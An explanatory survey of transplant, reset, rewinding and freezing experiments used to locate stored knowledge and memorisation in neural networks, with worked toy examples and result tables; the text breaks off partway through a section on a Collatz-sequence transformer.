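# Transplanting modules between trained and untrained networks to locate stored knowledge

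## What a transplant experiment is and what "located" can mean

In a transplant experiment, researchers put part of one neural network into another and test what the combined network can do. They usually want to find out where the original network stores a skill or a fact. If a network that could not translate can do so after receiving the lower half of a trained translation system, the ability was presumably in that half. Whether this follows depends on how the two networks are related, how much training the researchers allow after the transplant, and what they mean by "stored".

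### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear step (such as turning negative values into zero) and passes a new list on. The numbers in these lists are activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. Each slot in a list is a unit, and units between the input and the output are hidden units.

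A new network starts from random initialisation, which means the software draws every weight at random from a distribution suited to the layer's size and type. Training then runs through many examples. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and checkpoint 0 is the untrained network. Training often has a long general stage (pretraining) followed by a shorter stage on narrower data (fine-tuning). The pretrained model is then called the base model, and any model produced by training it further is its descendant. Most chatbots, for example, are descendants of a base model that only continued text.

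Many of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, runs these lists through a series of blocks, and turns the result into scores for the next token. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Attention uses several "heads" in parallel to move information between token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both layers add their output to the residual stream, a running total of the original token's numbers and everything earlier layers have added. Blocks are therefore easy to exchange, since any block of the right width will run in any slot, whether or not the result makes sense.

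GPT-style models have a single stack of such blocks and are called "decoder-only". The original transformer, built for translation, had an encoder stack that processed the source sentence and a decoder stack that produced the translation.

### The basic experiment and its variants

The researchers first choose a module, which is any part they can move as a unit, such as one layer, a block of layers, all the attention weights, all the MLP weights, an encoder, or a decoder. They copy its weights from a donor network into the matching place in a recipient. They may train part of the resulting hybrid further before measuring how well it does the task. Careful researchers also run a random control, in which they repeat the procedure with an untrained module in place of the trained one.

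Two questions sort most of the designs: how are donor and recipient related, and what do the researchers train afterwards?

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) took a trained image classifier and reset one layer to the exact random values it had at checkpoint 0, before training. They called this re-initialisation. It is a transplant in reverse, with the untrained network as donor. In a harsher version, re-randomisation, they gave the layer new random values instead. They used a single training run and did no further training after changing the layer.

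In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues copied the first few layers of a trained eight-layer image classifier into a network whose remaining layers were random, then trained the result. In one variant they froze the copied layers, so only the remaining layers learned. In another, all the layers learned. The second variant is an example of selective transfer, which starts a new network with some modules pretrained and the rest random.

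In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on invented facts about films, then copied chosen weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model without further training. When the networks come from independent training runs instead, researchers usually use stitching, in which a small trained connector joins the early layers of one frozen network to the late layers of another.

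| Donor and recipient | Trained afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of the same run | Nothing | Zhang and colleagues reset one layer to checkpoint 0 |
| Base model and descendant | Nothing | Nief and colleagues graft fine-tuned weights into the base |
| Trained donor, untrained recipient | The other modules | Yosinski and colleagues, copied layers frozen |
| Trained donor, untrained recipient | Everything | Yosinski and colleagues, all layers learning |
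| Independent runs | A connector | Stitching |

Other combinations exist. *Beyond Learning* (2026), for example, moves attention and feed-forward weights between language models and allows no fine-tuning or adapter afterwards.

How to interpret a transplant result depends on how much training follows. If nothing is trained after the move, a success is hard to explain unless the donor module brought something with it, but a failure may only mean that the parts did not fit. If everything is trained, fit is much less of a problem, but the hybrid may have learned the skill from scratch, so a success means little without a random control.

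Three related methods address similar questions. Ablation removes a module's contribution, typically by setting its activations to zero, and puts nothing trained in its place. Probing leaves the network unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict some property from a module's activations. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests finding where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in" by overwriting some of its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A transplant moves weights, so the new module still computes its own response to each input. Nief and colleagues preferred transplants for this reason, since patching an activation erases everything that earlier layers had put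 there, and one then can't tell whether a component retrieves a fact or merely passes it along.

### Four claims in one sentence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes localisation as finding the components where knowledge is "most decodable or most causally influential". These are different properties, and the causal one needs splitting further. Someone who writes that "the knowledge is in module M" may mean any of the following:

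- M is necessary. Remove it, or put an untrained version in its place, and the skill goes.
- M is sufficient in a given recipient. Add it and the skill appears.
- M speeds up learning. A network that starts with M acquires the skill in fewer training steps than one that starts with random weights in M's place.
- The information can be read out of M's output. A probe recovers it.

None of these implies any of the others.

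Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to separate necessity from sufficiency. In the first, the right answer appears only when components A and B both work. Removing either one destroys the answer, so both are necessary, but restoring A alone in a network where both are broken does nothing. In the second, either component is enough. Restoring A alone brings the answer back, so A is sufficient, but removing A from the intact network changes nothing because B still works. Real transformers contain circuits of the second kind, in which backup heads contribute little until someone removes the head that normally does the job.

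Nief and colleagues found both arrangements when they grafted fine-tuned weights at selected token positions. For some models and sentences, grafting at either the actor's name or the last token before the answer was enough, while others needed both. When the researchers grafted the weights everywhere except those two positions, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The fine-tuned weights were therefore needed in at least one of the two positions, though in some cases neither particular position was necessary.

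The result of a transplant also depends on the recipient. Weights fine-tuned on film facts work in a base model that already handles English sentences about actors, but there is little reason to expect them to produce a name in a randomly initialized network. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) similarly cautions about its own results that, although a small set of components restored a model's performance on a fact, other parameters may have contributed in ways the method did not capture.

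A probe may recover information that a network hardly uses, or barely detect information that affects the network's output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines models trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a distance, and the identity of the most recent bracket still open. Deleting the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the open bracket made performance collapse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse case in a vision model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them.

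The reverse can happen in a toy network where M passes two binary inputs through unchanged and the later layers compute whether they differ. Removing M leaves the later layers without input, and restoring it brings back the answer, so M is both necessary and sufficient in this network. But a linear probe on M's output cannot detect whether the inputs differ, because no weighted sum with a single cut-off separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. A more flexible probe could easily do so. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent.

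A successful probe also doesn't show that training put the information there. One of the earliest papers on the method, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), found that the random layers of an untrained network already cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) ran the same check on a network that generates molecules. For every chemical property, probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. Information can therefore be readable by a probe without making a network learn faster, because any speed-up is measured against the untrained network, where that information is already readable.

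Even when several kinds of evidence tie a component to a behavior, the component may not be sufficient to produce that behavior in another context. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that a 7-billion-parameter model used to add and subtract clock times. Ablating five heads reduced performance on these problems far more than on other tasks. Probes could read the type of task from the heads' activations, and restoring the leading head's own activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but control activations from a problem that required the same operation as the recipient raised it by 1.338. The patch had therefore carried over general context rather than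 the operation. The experiment tested activations rather than weights, and it covers only the heads and prompts Quirke tried, but a transplanted module can likewise fail to carry its function into another network.

Faster learning is the loosest of the four claims. A language model pretrained before a film came out will learn its cast from a few articles, while an untrained network would have to learn English first. Yet nobody could have read the cast out of the pretrained model, and no part of it was sufficient to name the actors. In a more extreme case, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it on images cut into blocks and shuffled, down to single pixels, where the visual features from pretraining were useless. As the blocks shrank, networks with a random start learned much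 more slowly, while those with a pretrained start kept roughly their usual speed. The researchers attributed this to low-level statistics of the pixel values.

The implication also fails in the other direction. Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers of a trained classifier, put new random layers on top, and trained those on the same task. When they split the network in the middle, the new network performed worse than the original, whose layers had all been trained together from scratch. This happened even though the same lower layers were, by construction, sufficient with their original upper layers.

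### Two networks that agree and cannot exchange parts

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows why a module can work in one network and fail in another. It uses two networks, each with inputs x1 and x2, two hidden units, one output and no non-linear step.

Network A has first layer [[1,0],[0,1]] and second layer [1,0]. Its first hidden unit holds x1 and its second holds x2. The second layer outputs the first hidden unit, so A computes x1.

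Network B has first layer [[0,1],[1,0]] and second layer [0,1]. Its first hidden unit holds x2 and its second holds x1. The second layer outputs the second hidden unit's value, so B also computes x1.

No test of inputs and outputs can tell A from B. Now join A's first layer to B's second layer. The hidden units hold x1 and x2 in that order, B's second layer outputs the second one, and the hybrid computes x2. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 5:

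| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A's first layer, B's second layer | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with a connector that swaps the hidden units | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The hybrid is wrong on every input where x1 and x2 differ, even though a probe could read x1 from A's first layer without error. The connector [[0,1],[1,0]], which swaps the two hidden values, repairs the hybrid completely and adds no information about the input (a trained connector can do more than reorder, which is a separate problem). So a failed transplant doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge was missing from the module, because the recipient's next layer may just take it from a different slot.

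This is an instance of a general symmetry that *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with observing in 1990. Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Replacing the first layer W1 with P·W1 and the second layer W2 with W2·Pᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the reordering, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Applying the swap to A gives exactly B. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, and *Git Re-Basin* calculates that a plain network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent versions. Which version a training run reaches depends on the random seed.

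Units can differ in scale as well as order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that, with the common activation function that sets negative values to zero, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by 10 and divide the weights coming out by 10 without changing the output. In a hybrid that combines one version's incoming weights with the other's outgoing weights, the unit's signal would be ten times too strong or too weak. In a transformer, one can also rotate the whole residual stream if one rotates every matrix connected to it to match. To align two independently trained transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore estimates one rotation for the residual stream, plus a reordering of the MLP units and attention heads in every layer.

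In some cases, much of the mismatch between real networks is of this harmless kind. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one image classifier to match another from a separate run. On a small image dataset, they could then blend the two sets of weights in any proportion with no rise in loss. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, reordering reduced the rise but did not eliminate it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that networks with similar outputs may have representations that really do differ, in which case no reordering will make their parts interchangeable.

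Co-adaptation is the mutual fit between modules that trained together, and moving one of them can destroy it. In the toy example, the modules are co-adapted in that they use the same slot for x1. Yosinski and colleagues used the term "fragile co-adaptation" for a case that is harder to repair, where features on neighbouring layers depend on one another in a way that the upper layers could not relearn if trained alone. Co-adaptation also means that the effect of swapping one module can depend on which version of another is present, which researchers measure as an interaction.

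### Why relatives are easier to mix

Models descended from one pretrained checkpoint largely avoid the problem. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that pretraining determines what each hidden unit does, and that fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to undo this. If two descendants inherit the same order of units, a layer moved from one to the other will receive its inputs in the same order as before.

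The shared ancestor has to be a trained network. Neyshabur and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained to classify chest X-rays, using a similarity score in which 1 means that two layers represent the images identically. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights scored 0.82 in an early layer, while two trained from scratch scored 0.009. Blending the weights of two fine-tuned networks did not hurt performance, but blends of two networks trained from scratch failed, even when both had started from identical random weights.

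Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the same thing in language models by comparing eight base models with their instruction-tuned descendants block by block. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.99 or higher in every pair. To check that this reflected the order of the units, Wang shuffled the MLP units inside one base-model block without changing what the block computes, and the similarity of the MLP weights dropped from 1.000 to 0.002.

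Descent from a base model does not guarantee compatibility with it, however. Qwen2.5 models that had gone through long further pretraining on code or mathematics had similarities of only 0.52 to 0.75 with their own base models. Wang also gradually changed the weights of single blocks from the descendant's to the base model's, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In four ordinary instruction-tuned models, the loss never rose by more than 0.0062 nats, but in the coding model it rose by up to 9.09. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a rise of one nat means that the model gives the correct token about a third of its former probability. Even an ordinary instruction-tuned model can contain a block that is sensitive to this change. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing most of the inner blocks had little effect, but changing the last one raised the loss by 2.76 nats. A failed transplant of that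 block would be weak evidence about what it stores.

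## Resetting trained layers to their starting values

The simplest transplant is re-initialisation, which puts a layer's own untrained weights back into the trained network. If the network still works, the changes training made to that layer were unnecessary for the task, though this conclusion depends heavily on all the other layers keeping their trained weights.

### The procedure and the first results

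Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint before training and after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. They then reset one layer of the trained network to its values from before training, or to new random values drawn from the same distribution as those starting values, and measured the error on test images without retraining. A layer can also be loaded from a checkpoint partway through training, which later studies call rewinding. Zhang and colleagues called a layer "critical" if resetting it greatly increased the error and "ambient" if resetting it made almost no difference. They set no numerical threshold because the contrast was sharp enough without one.

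Their first network had three layers of 256 units plus a final layer that chose the label, and it had learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Replacing the values in any one layer with new random ones reduced the network to guessing. Resetting a single layer to its original starting values did serious damage only when it was the first layer, and had little effect for any of the others.

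Zhang and colleagues measured in two ways how far each layer's weights had moved during training, and found no obvious link with how much the layer mattered. Spare capacity was a better predictor. Wider networks tolerated resets better, and networks of this type tolerated them less well on CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs are harder to classify than digits.

The location of the critical layers also depended on the architecture. In VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, they were near the input. In ResNets, whose blocks add their output to a running total much as transformer blocks do, the critical blocks were scattered through the network, often at the start of a "stage", where the image representation changes size.

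The table gives test error in per cent for three ResNets of increasing depth. The reset column gives the average error after resetting one block at a time, covering every block except the first in each stage. For the last two columns, the researchers trained new networks with all those blocks either frozen at their random starting values or left out.

| Dataset and network | Intact | One block reset | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
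|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |

The removal figures are the same for all three networks because the networks differ only in how many of these blocks they have, so removing the blocks leaves the same small network. Resetting one block barely affects the deeper networks' performance. The ResNet50 average on ImageNet is a weaker guide to the effect of resetting any one block, since a spread of 5.36 points means some blocks mattered far more than others.

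Freezing or removing blocks tests something different from resetting them, because the remaining layers learn the task with those blocks already frozen or missing. An error of 36.03% with the blocks frozen shows that ResNet101 can learn most of the task without training those blocks, but it doesn't show that the ordinary ResNet101 left them unused. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that random blocks help on ImageNet, because removing them raised the error more than freezing them did. That holds for the two deeper networks, but ResNet50 did worse with frozen random blocks than with the blocks removed.

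These are old networks, and the researchers trained them without two standard techniques, weight decay (which keeps weights small) and batch normalisation (which rescales activations). Using both reduced ResNet50's ImageNet error from 34.8% to 25.0%, and the contrast between critical and ambient layers remained. But in some of the networks trained with both techniques, resetting many of the layers to checkpoint 1 did more harm than resetting them to checkpoint 0, which undoes more of the training.

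### Why a layer's own random values can be harmless

With enough units, a random layer's weighted sums preserve most of the information in its input, but in a scrambled arrangement. The layers above learn throughout training to use that particular arrangement. A new random draw scrambles the input differently, so their learned weights no longer match the arrangement they receive.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows how this can happen. Let its first layer start at [[1,0],[0,1]], so that the hidden units hold x1 and x2. Suppose training shrinks the second unit's weight from 1 to 0.2 and sets the output layer to [1,0], which reads only the first unit. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 5:

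| First layer | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reset to its starting values | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| New draw, [[0,1],[1,0]] | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Resetting the layer to its starting values undoes a large change but doesn't affect the output, because the output layer never used the unit that changed. This is one reason the distance a layer moves during training is a poor measure of its importance. Replacing the layer's weights with a new random draw ruins the output, even though the new weights are just as good on their own.

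If resetting a layer to its initial values does no harm, the changes it learned in training were unnecessary. The layer itself may still be indispensable, because giving it new random values can still break the network. Its neighbours were trained partly to work with its original random values. Many ResNet blocks tolerate even a new draw. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the block's input also travels around it unchanged and can dominate what the block adds.

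### Single resets and joint resets

Even if each of several layers can be reset harmlessly on its own, the network may still depend on what those layers learned. Zhang and colleagues tested this by resetting groups of layers in several networks, including a digit classifier with five layers of 256 units and a final classifying layer. In that network, any single layer above the first could be reset with little harm, but resetting all of them together broke the network. When the researchers reset every other layer instead, the network still worked with about half its layers at their starting values. Deep ResNets behaved similarly, although the shallow ResNet18 tolerated group resets fairly well.

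Redundancy is enough to produce this result. A network might label a picture "cat" when its cat score exceeds 1. Two of its residual blocks each add 0 to the score for cat pictures before training and 2 after training.

| Block 1 | Block 2 | Cat score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 4 | Cat |
| Reset | Trained | 2 | Cat |
| Trained | Reset | 2 | Cat |
| Reset | Reset | 0 | Not cat |

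Resetting one block at a time would make both blocks look unimportant, although together they hold everything the network learned about cats. Even without redundancy, resets that do no harm individually can change the network's answer when combined, because small errors add up. If each reset shifts the score by a third of the margin, any two leave the answer unchanged, but four change it.

A dark spot on such a map is ambiguous as well. Everything in a plain network passes through the first layer, so a bad first layer spoils the input to all the others, whatever they have stored. A layer-by-layer map therefore shows how much the finished network depends on each layer's training when all the other layers are intact. Reading it as a map of storage requires also assuming that the layers' effects add up, which the joint resets contradict. Testing every combination of resets would settle the matter,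 but a network with 16 resettable blocks has 65,536 combinations.

### Module criticality

A full reset gives one number per layer and doesn't test any values between the trained and untrained weights. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, proposed a finer measure. They move a module's weights in a straight line back towards their starting values and measure how far the weights can go before the network fails, and how much random noise they tolerate along the way.

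Call the module's starting weights θ0 and its trained weights θF. A point on the line between them is

θα = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θF

where α = 1 means fully trained and α = 0 means fully reset. The module's criticality is

μ = min over α and σ of α²·‖θF − θ0‖² / σ²

Here ‖θF − θ0‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. Both α and σ lie between 0 and 1. The minimum is taken only over pairs (α, σ) that keep the network's average training error at or below a chosen limit ε when this module uses the noisy θα and the rest of the network keeps its trained weights.

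Two modules can both have a squared change of 100 but differ widely in criticality. If the first still works at α = 0.2 with noise of 0.5, its criticality is at most 0.04 × 100 / 0.25 = 16. If the lowest value for the second comes from α = 0.9 with noise of 0.1, its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.01 = 8,100. The first module can move most of the way back to its starting values through a wide valley of low error, while the second is in a narrow valley and can move only a short distance.

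Chatterji and colleagues also repeated the plain resets on a ResNet18, resetting each convolution (a layer of small filters that scan the image) instead of whole blocks. Most resets made little difference, but one convolution in the second stage was critical. The pattern was similar with a different optimiser and a different kind of random start.

They score a whole network by adding up the criticalities of its modules, and they argue that networks with lower totals should do better on new data. The sum has the same weakness as single resets, because it tests each module with all the others fully trained. Their bound on test error uses a slightly different quantity that requires moving all the modules at once.

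### How much the training method matters

In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same ImageNet data with different methods. They re-randomised one layer at a time, giving it new random values, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed on a scale from 0% to 100%. They call this measure "criticality", but it is not the quantity in the formula above.

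No layer could be reset harmlessly in all fifty models. One convolution deep in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which blends other pictures into the training images. Only a few layers, including the first convolution and the final classifier, were critical in every model. Training on images altered to fool the network made layers more critical on average, and stronger alterations had a larger effect. Several self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images first, made the early layers more important and left many later layers nearly dispensable.

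Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over three random draws, but the standard error still reached 45% for a few layers in some models. A layer with that much spread can look dispensable under one draw and vital under another, so a single re-randomisation is weak evidence about it. The broad differences between training methods are more reliable than any one cell of the map. They also suggest that where a ResNet-50 keeps its knowledge of ImageNet depends on its training recipe.

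### Looking for memorised examples

Rewinding can also address the narrower question of where a network stores its memories of individual training images. Researchers give some of the images random wrong labels, which the network can reproduce only by memorising those images. If it stops reproducing the labels when a layer is reset, that layer is a candidate for where the memories are stored. Two studies tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

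In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They first randomised some of the labels, half of them in the main experiments. Early in training, the networks gave many mislabelled images their true labels. Later they memorised the wrong labels, and their accuracy on new images fell.

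The researchers then took a VGG-16 network trained for up to 1,000 epochs and rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer, while the three layers above it kept their final weights, brought accuracy on new images back to more than 90% of its peak during training. Rewinding early layers did not produce this recovery. In a ResNet18, resetting the last layer worked best when it went all the way back to checkpoint 0. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the deeper layers, which agreed with their separate analysis of how the layers grouped the images.

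Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, mislabelled 10% of the images in three small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and trained networks on them for 50 epochs. They also rewound one layer at a time, but checked whether the network still gave the mislabelled training images their wrong labels. Rewinding the final layers made little difference, even to checkpoints from before epoch 30, when the whole network had learned fewer than 20% of those labels. The layers that mattered varied with the architecture and dataset, and tended to be the ones that also mattered for correctly labelled images.

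The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two teams measured different things. Suppose one training photograph of a cat carries the label "dog". Stephenson and colleagues asked whether the rewound network recognises new cats, while Maini and colleagues asked whether it still calls that one photograph a dog. A network could do both, for example if its last convolutional layer had learned something that makes it worse at recognising new images, while several other layers held enough to reproduce the memorised label. Differences between the studies in the share of wrong labels, the number of classes, the length of training and the networks could also contribute to the disagreement.

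*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, without changing any weights, one can recover true labels from the layer outputs of networks that have memorised wrong ones. Rewinding a late layer may therefore uncover information that the earlier layers retained.

Maini and colleagues added a second test that supports a stronger inference. They reset one layer to its starting values, froze the rest, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those images. In these cases the other layers must have contained the memorised information, so the reset layer's original weights were not needed to reproduce it.

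The test is informative only if the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the retrained layer may have reached a different solution. In one MNIST network, the fifth layer passed 70% accuracy on the mislabelled images during retraining but finished below 10%. Someone who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that this layer stored the memorised labels.

The researchers eventually examined individual units and filters instead of whole layers. In a CIFAR-10 network, switching off about 5 units or filters on average was enough to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. Those few were scattered over many layers. Memorisation can thus be quite localised in a network even when resetting layers can't locate it.

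### Resets in language models

Researchers who study fine-tuned language models usually reset layers to their pretrained weights. A reset to checkpoint 0 would also wipe out whatever that layer learned about language in general, whereas a return to the base model removes only what fine-tuning added. (Resetting all the attention or MLP weights and then training further is a different experiment, about learning speed.)

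Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, extended the mislabelling experiment to text. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong, and then replaced layers with those of a matching model trained on the correct labels. To test the method, they forced the memorisation into two known layers. Swapping and retraining layers identified them almost every time, while probes and a gradient-based method picked a correct layer only a little over 60% of the time.

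In ordinary models, no single layer held the memories. For most combinations of model and task, replacing even the most influential layer produced less than 15% of the effect of replacing all twelve. In two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely, completely undoing the memorisation required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, the reverse of what Stephenson and colleagues had found for images. Dankers and Titov caution that this does not necessarily mean early layers hold most of the information. A mislabelled sentence drifts gradually from its true class towards the wrong one as it passes through the layers, and the drift is easier to stop near the beginning.

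It is still unsettled which layers store text that models can recite word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites evidence for an attention head in the lower layers, but also a study that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced memorised passages through the training of the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public. The influences on recitation were spread across the network but peaked in the lower layers. Setting a very small set of weights to zero stopped the recitation with little effect on other text, which shows that recitation depends on those weights. Eichin and colleagues did not rewind the weights to earlier checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't show whether recitation depends on changes made to them at any particular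 time in training.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved to larger models and to resetting groups of layers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets each. They then reset runs of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and ranked the layers by the resulting loss. Each model's rankings were similar across datasets, with average rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.87 (1 means identical rankings).

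The datasets ranged from school mathematics to yes-or-no questions. If the same layers rank highest for all of them, the ranking mostly reflects how that model responds to fine-tuning, rather than where it stores particular knowledge. Liu and colleagues could predict the ranking fairly well before any fine-tuning, from how sharply the model's activations changed between neighbouring layers.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2019 experiments. The team studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves on some mathematics tests even when its training rewards are unrelated to good reasoning. The likely explanation is that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining and that the extra training made it better at retrieving the answers. The team reset the MLP weights of layers 18 to 20 to the base model's values and retested the model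 on questions they classed as leaked.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78% | 50% |
| After further training | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset to base | 86% | 72% |

The reset removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so much of the gain survived without the layers' new weights. The base model also already answered most of the leaked MATH-500 questions. Yan and colleagues' description of the layers as a trigger for retrieval that is partly distributed fits these results better than their other description, primary storage for the memorised answers, which overstates the evidence.

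Randomising the same layers cut MATH-500 accuracy to 34%, far below the base model's, whereas returning them to their base values lowered it by 12 points. This repeats the older contrast between re-initialisation and re-randomisation in a modern setting. The randomised test alone would have suggested that these layers held nearly two-thirds of the model's performance on these questions.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the new weights in a few layers and returning everything else to base. The base model scored 50% on MinervaMath. It scored 32% with new weights only in layers 21 and 22, 42% with new weights only in layers 18 to 20, and 46% with new weights in both groups. If these layers contained the memorised answers in a form the base model could use, adding them should have helped. All three hybrids did worse than the base model, which suggests that the layers had changed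 to suit one another and the rest of the further-trained network.

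## Freezing a trained part and training a new partner for it

A reset layer has to work with its neighbours immediately, without further training. When researchers freeze a trained module and train a new partner for it from random weights, the partner can adapt to however the module arranges its information. But the partner can also learn the task by itself, so the experiment needs a control in which the frozen module has random weights.

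### Giving a network its own layers back

In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer image classifier on each half. They then froze the first n layers of the A network, put randomly initialized layers on top and trained the new layers on B, for every n from 1 to 7. To control for how well new layers fit frozen ones, they did the same with the first n layers of the B network and called the result a "selffer" network.

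The original B network classified 62.5% of test images correctly. A selffer matched this with one or two frozen layers. Its accuracy was lower with three to six, most clearly with four or five, and returned to near the original with seven. Lost co-adaptation between layers caused the drop.

With three to five layers transplanted from A, most of the loss was the same dip. Specialisation in A's classes caused most of the loss only when six or seven layers were transplanted. Someone who ran only the transplants from A to B would have attributed the whole loss to specialisation. The loss also depended on how different the tasks were. By the last layer, it was about 8 points when the classes were split at random, but 25 when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

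The team also tried frozen random layers. Accuracy dropped a lot with one or two, and was close to chance with three or more. But the network with three random layers also failed to learn its training images, and Yosinski and colleagues thought that different settings might help a great deal. The near-chance accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the trained layers hold something essential, because training may have failed for reasons other than how much information the random layers pass on.

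### One step of the Collatz sequence

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, applied the design to computing one step of the Collatz sequence, a task with a known correct answer for every input. Each step halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. A transformer reads the digits of a number in some base and writes the digits of the next number. In base 8, for example, the input 80 is written 120 and the correct output, 40, is written 50. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is correct.

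The model has an encoder that processes the input digits and a decoder that reads the encoder's output through attention and writes the answer. The boundary between the two is an obvious place to split the model.

Networks on this task often show grokking, generalising long after they have fitted the training set. Their accuracy on numbers they haven't trained on stays low for tens of thousands of steps and then climbs quickly. The delay could arise because the encoder is slow to form a useful representation of the number, or because it forms one early but the decoder is slow to learn to use it.

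The study first appeared in the spring of 2026 and argued for a slow decoder, on three results:

- With a new decoder on a frozen, fully trained encoder, the network passed 70% accuracy at step 24,000. A network training both halves from scratch needed 66,000 steps.
- With the halves reversed, so that a new encoder had to learn to work with a frozen trained decoder, accuracy stalled or fell.
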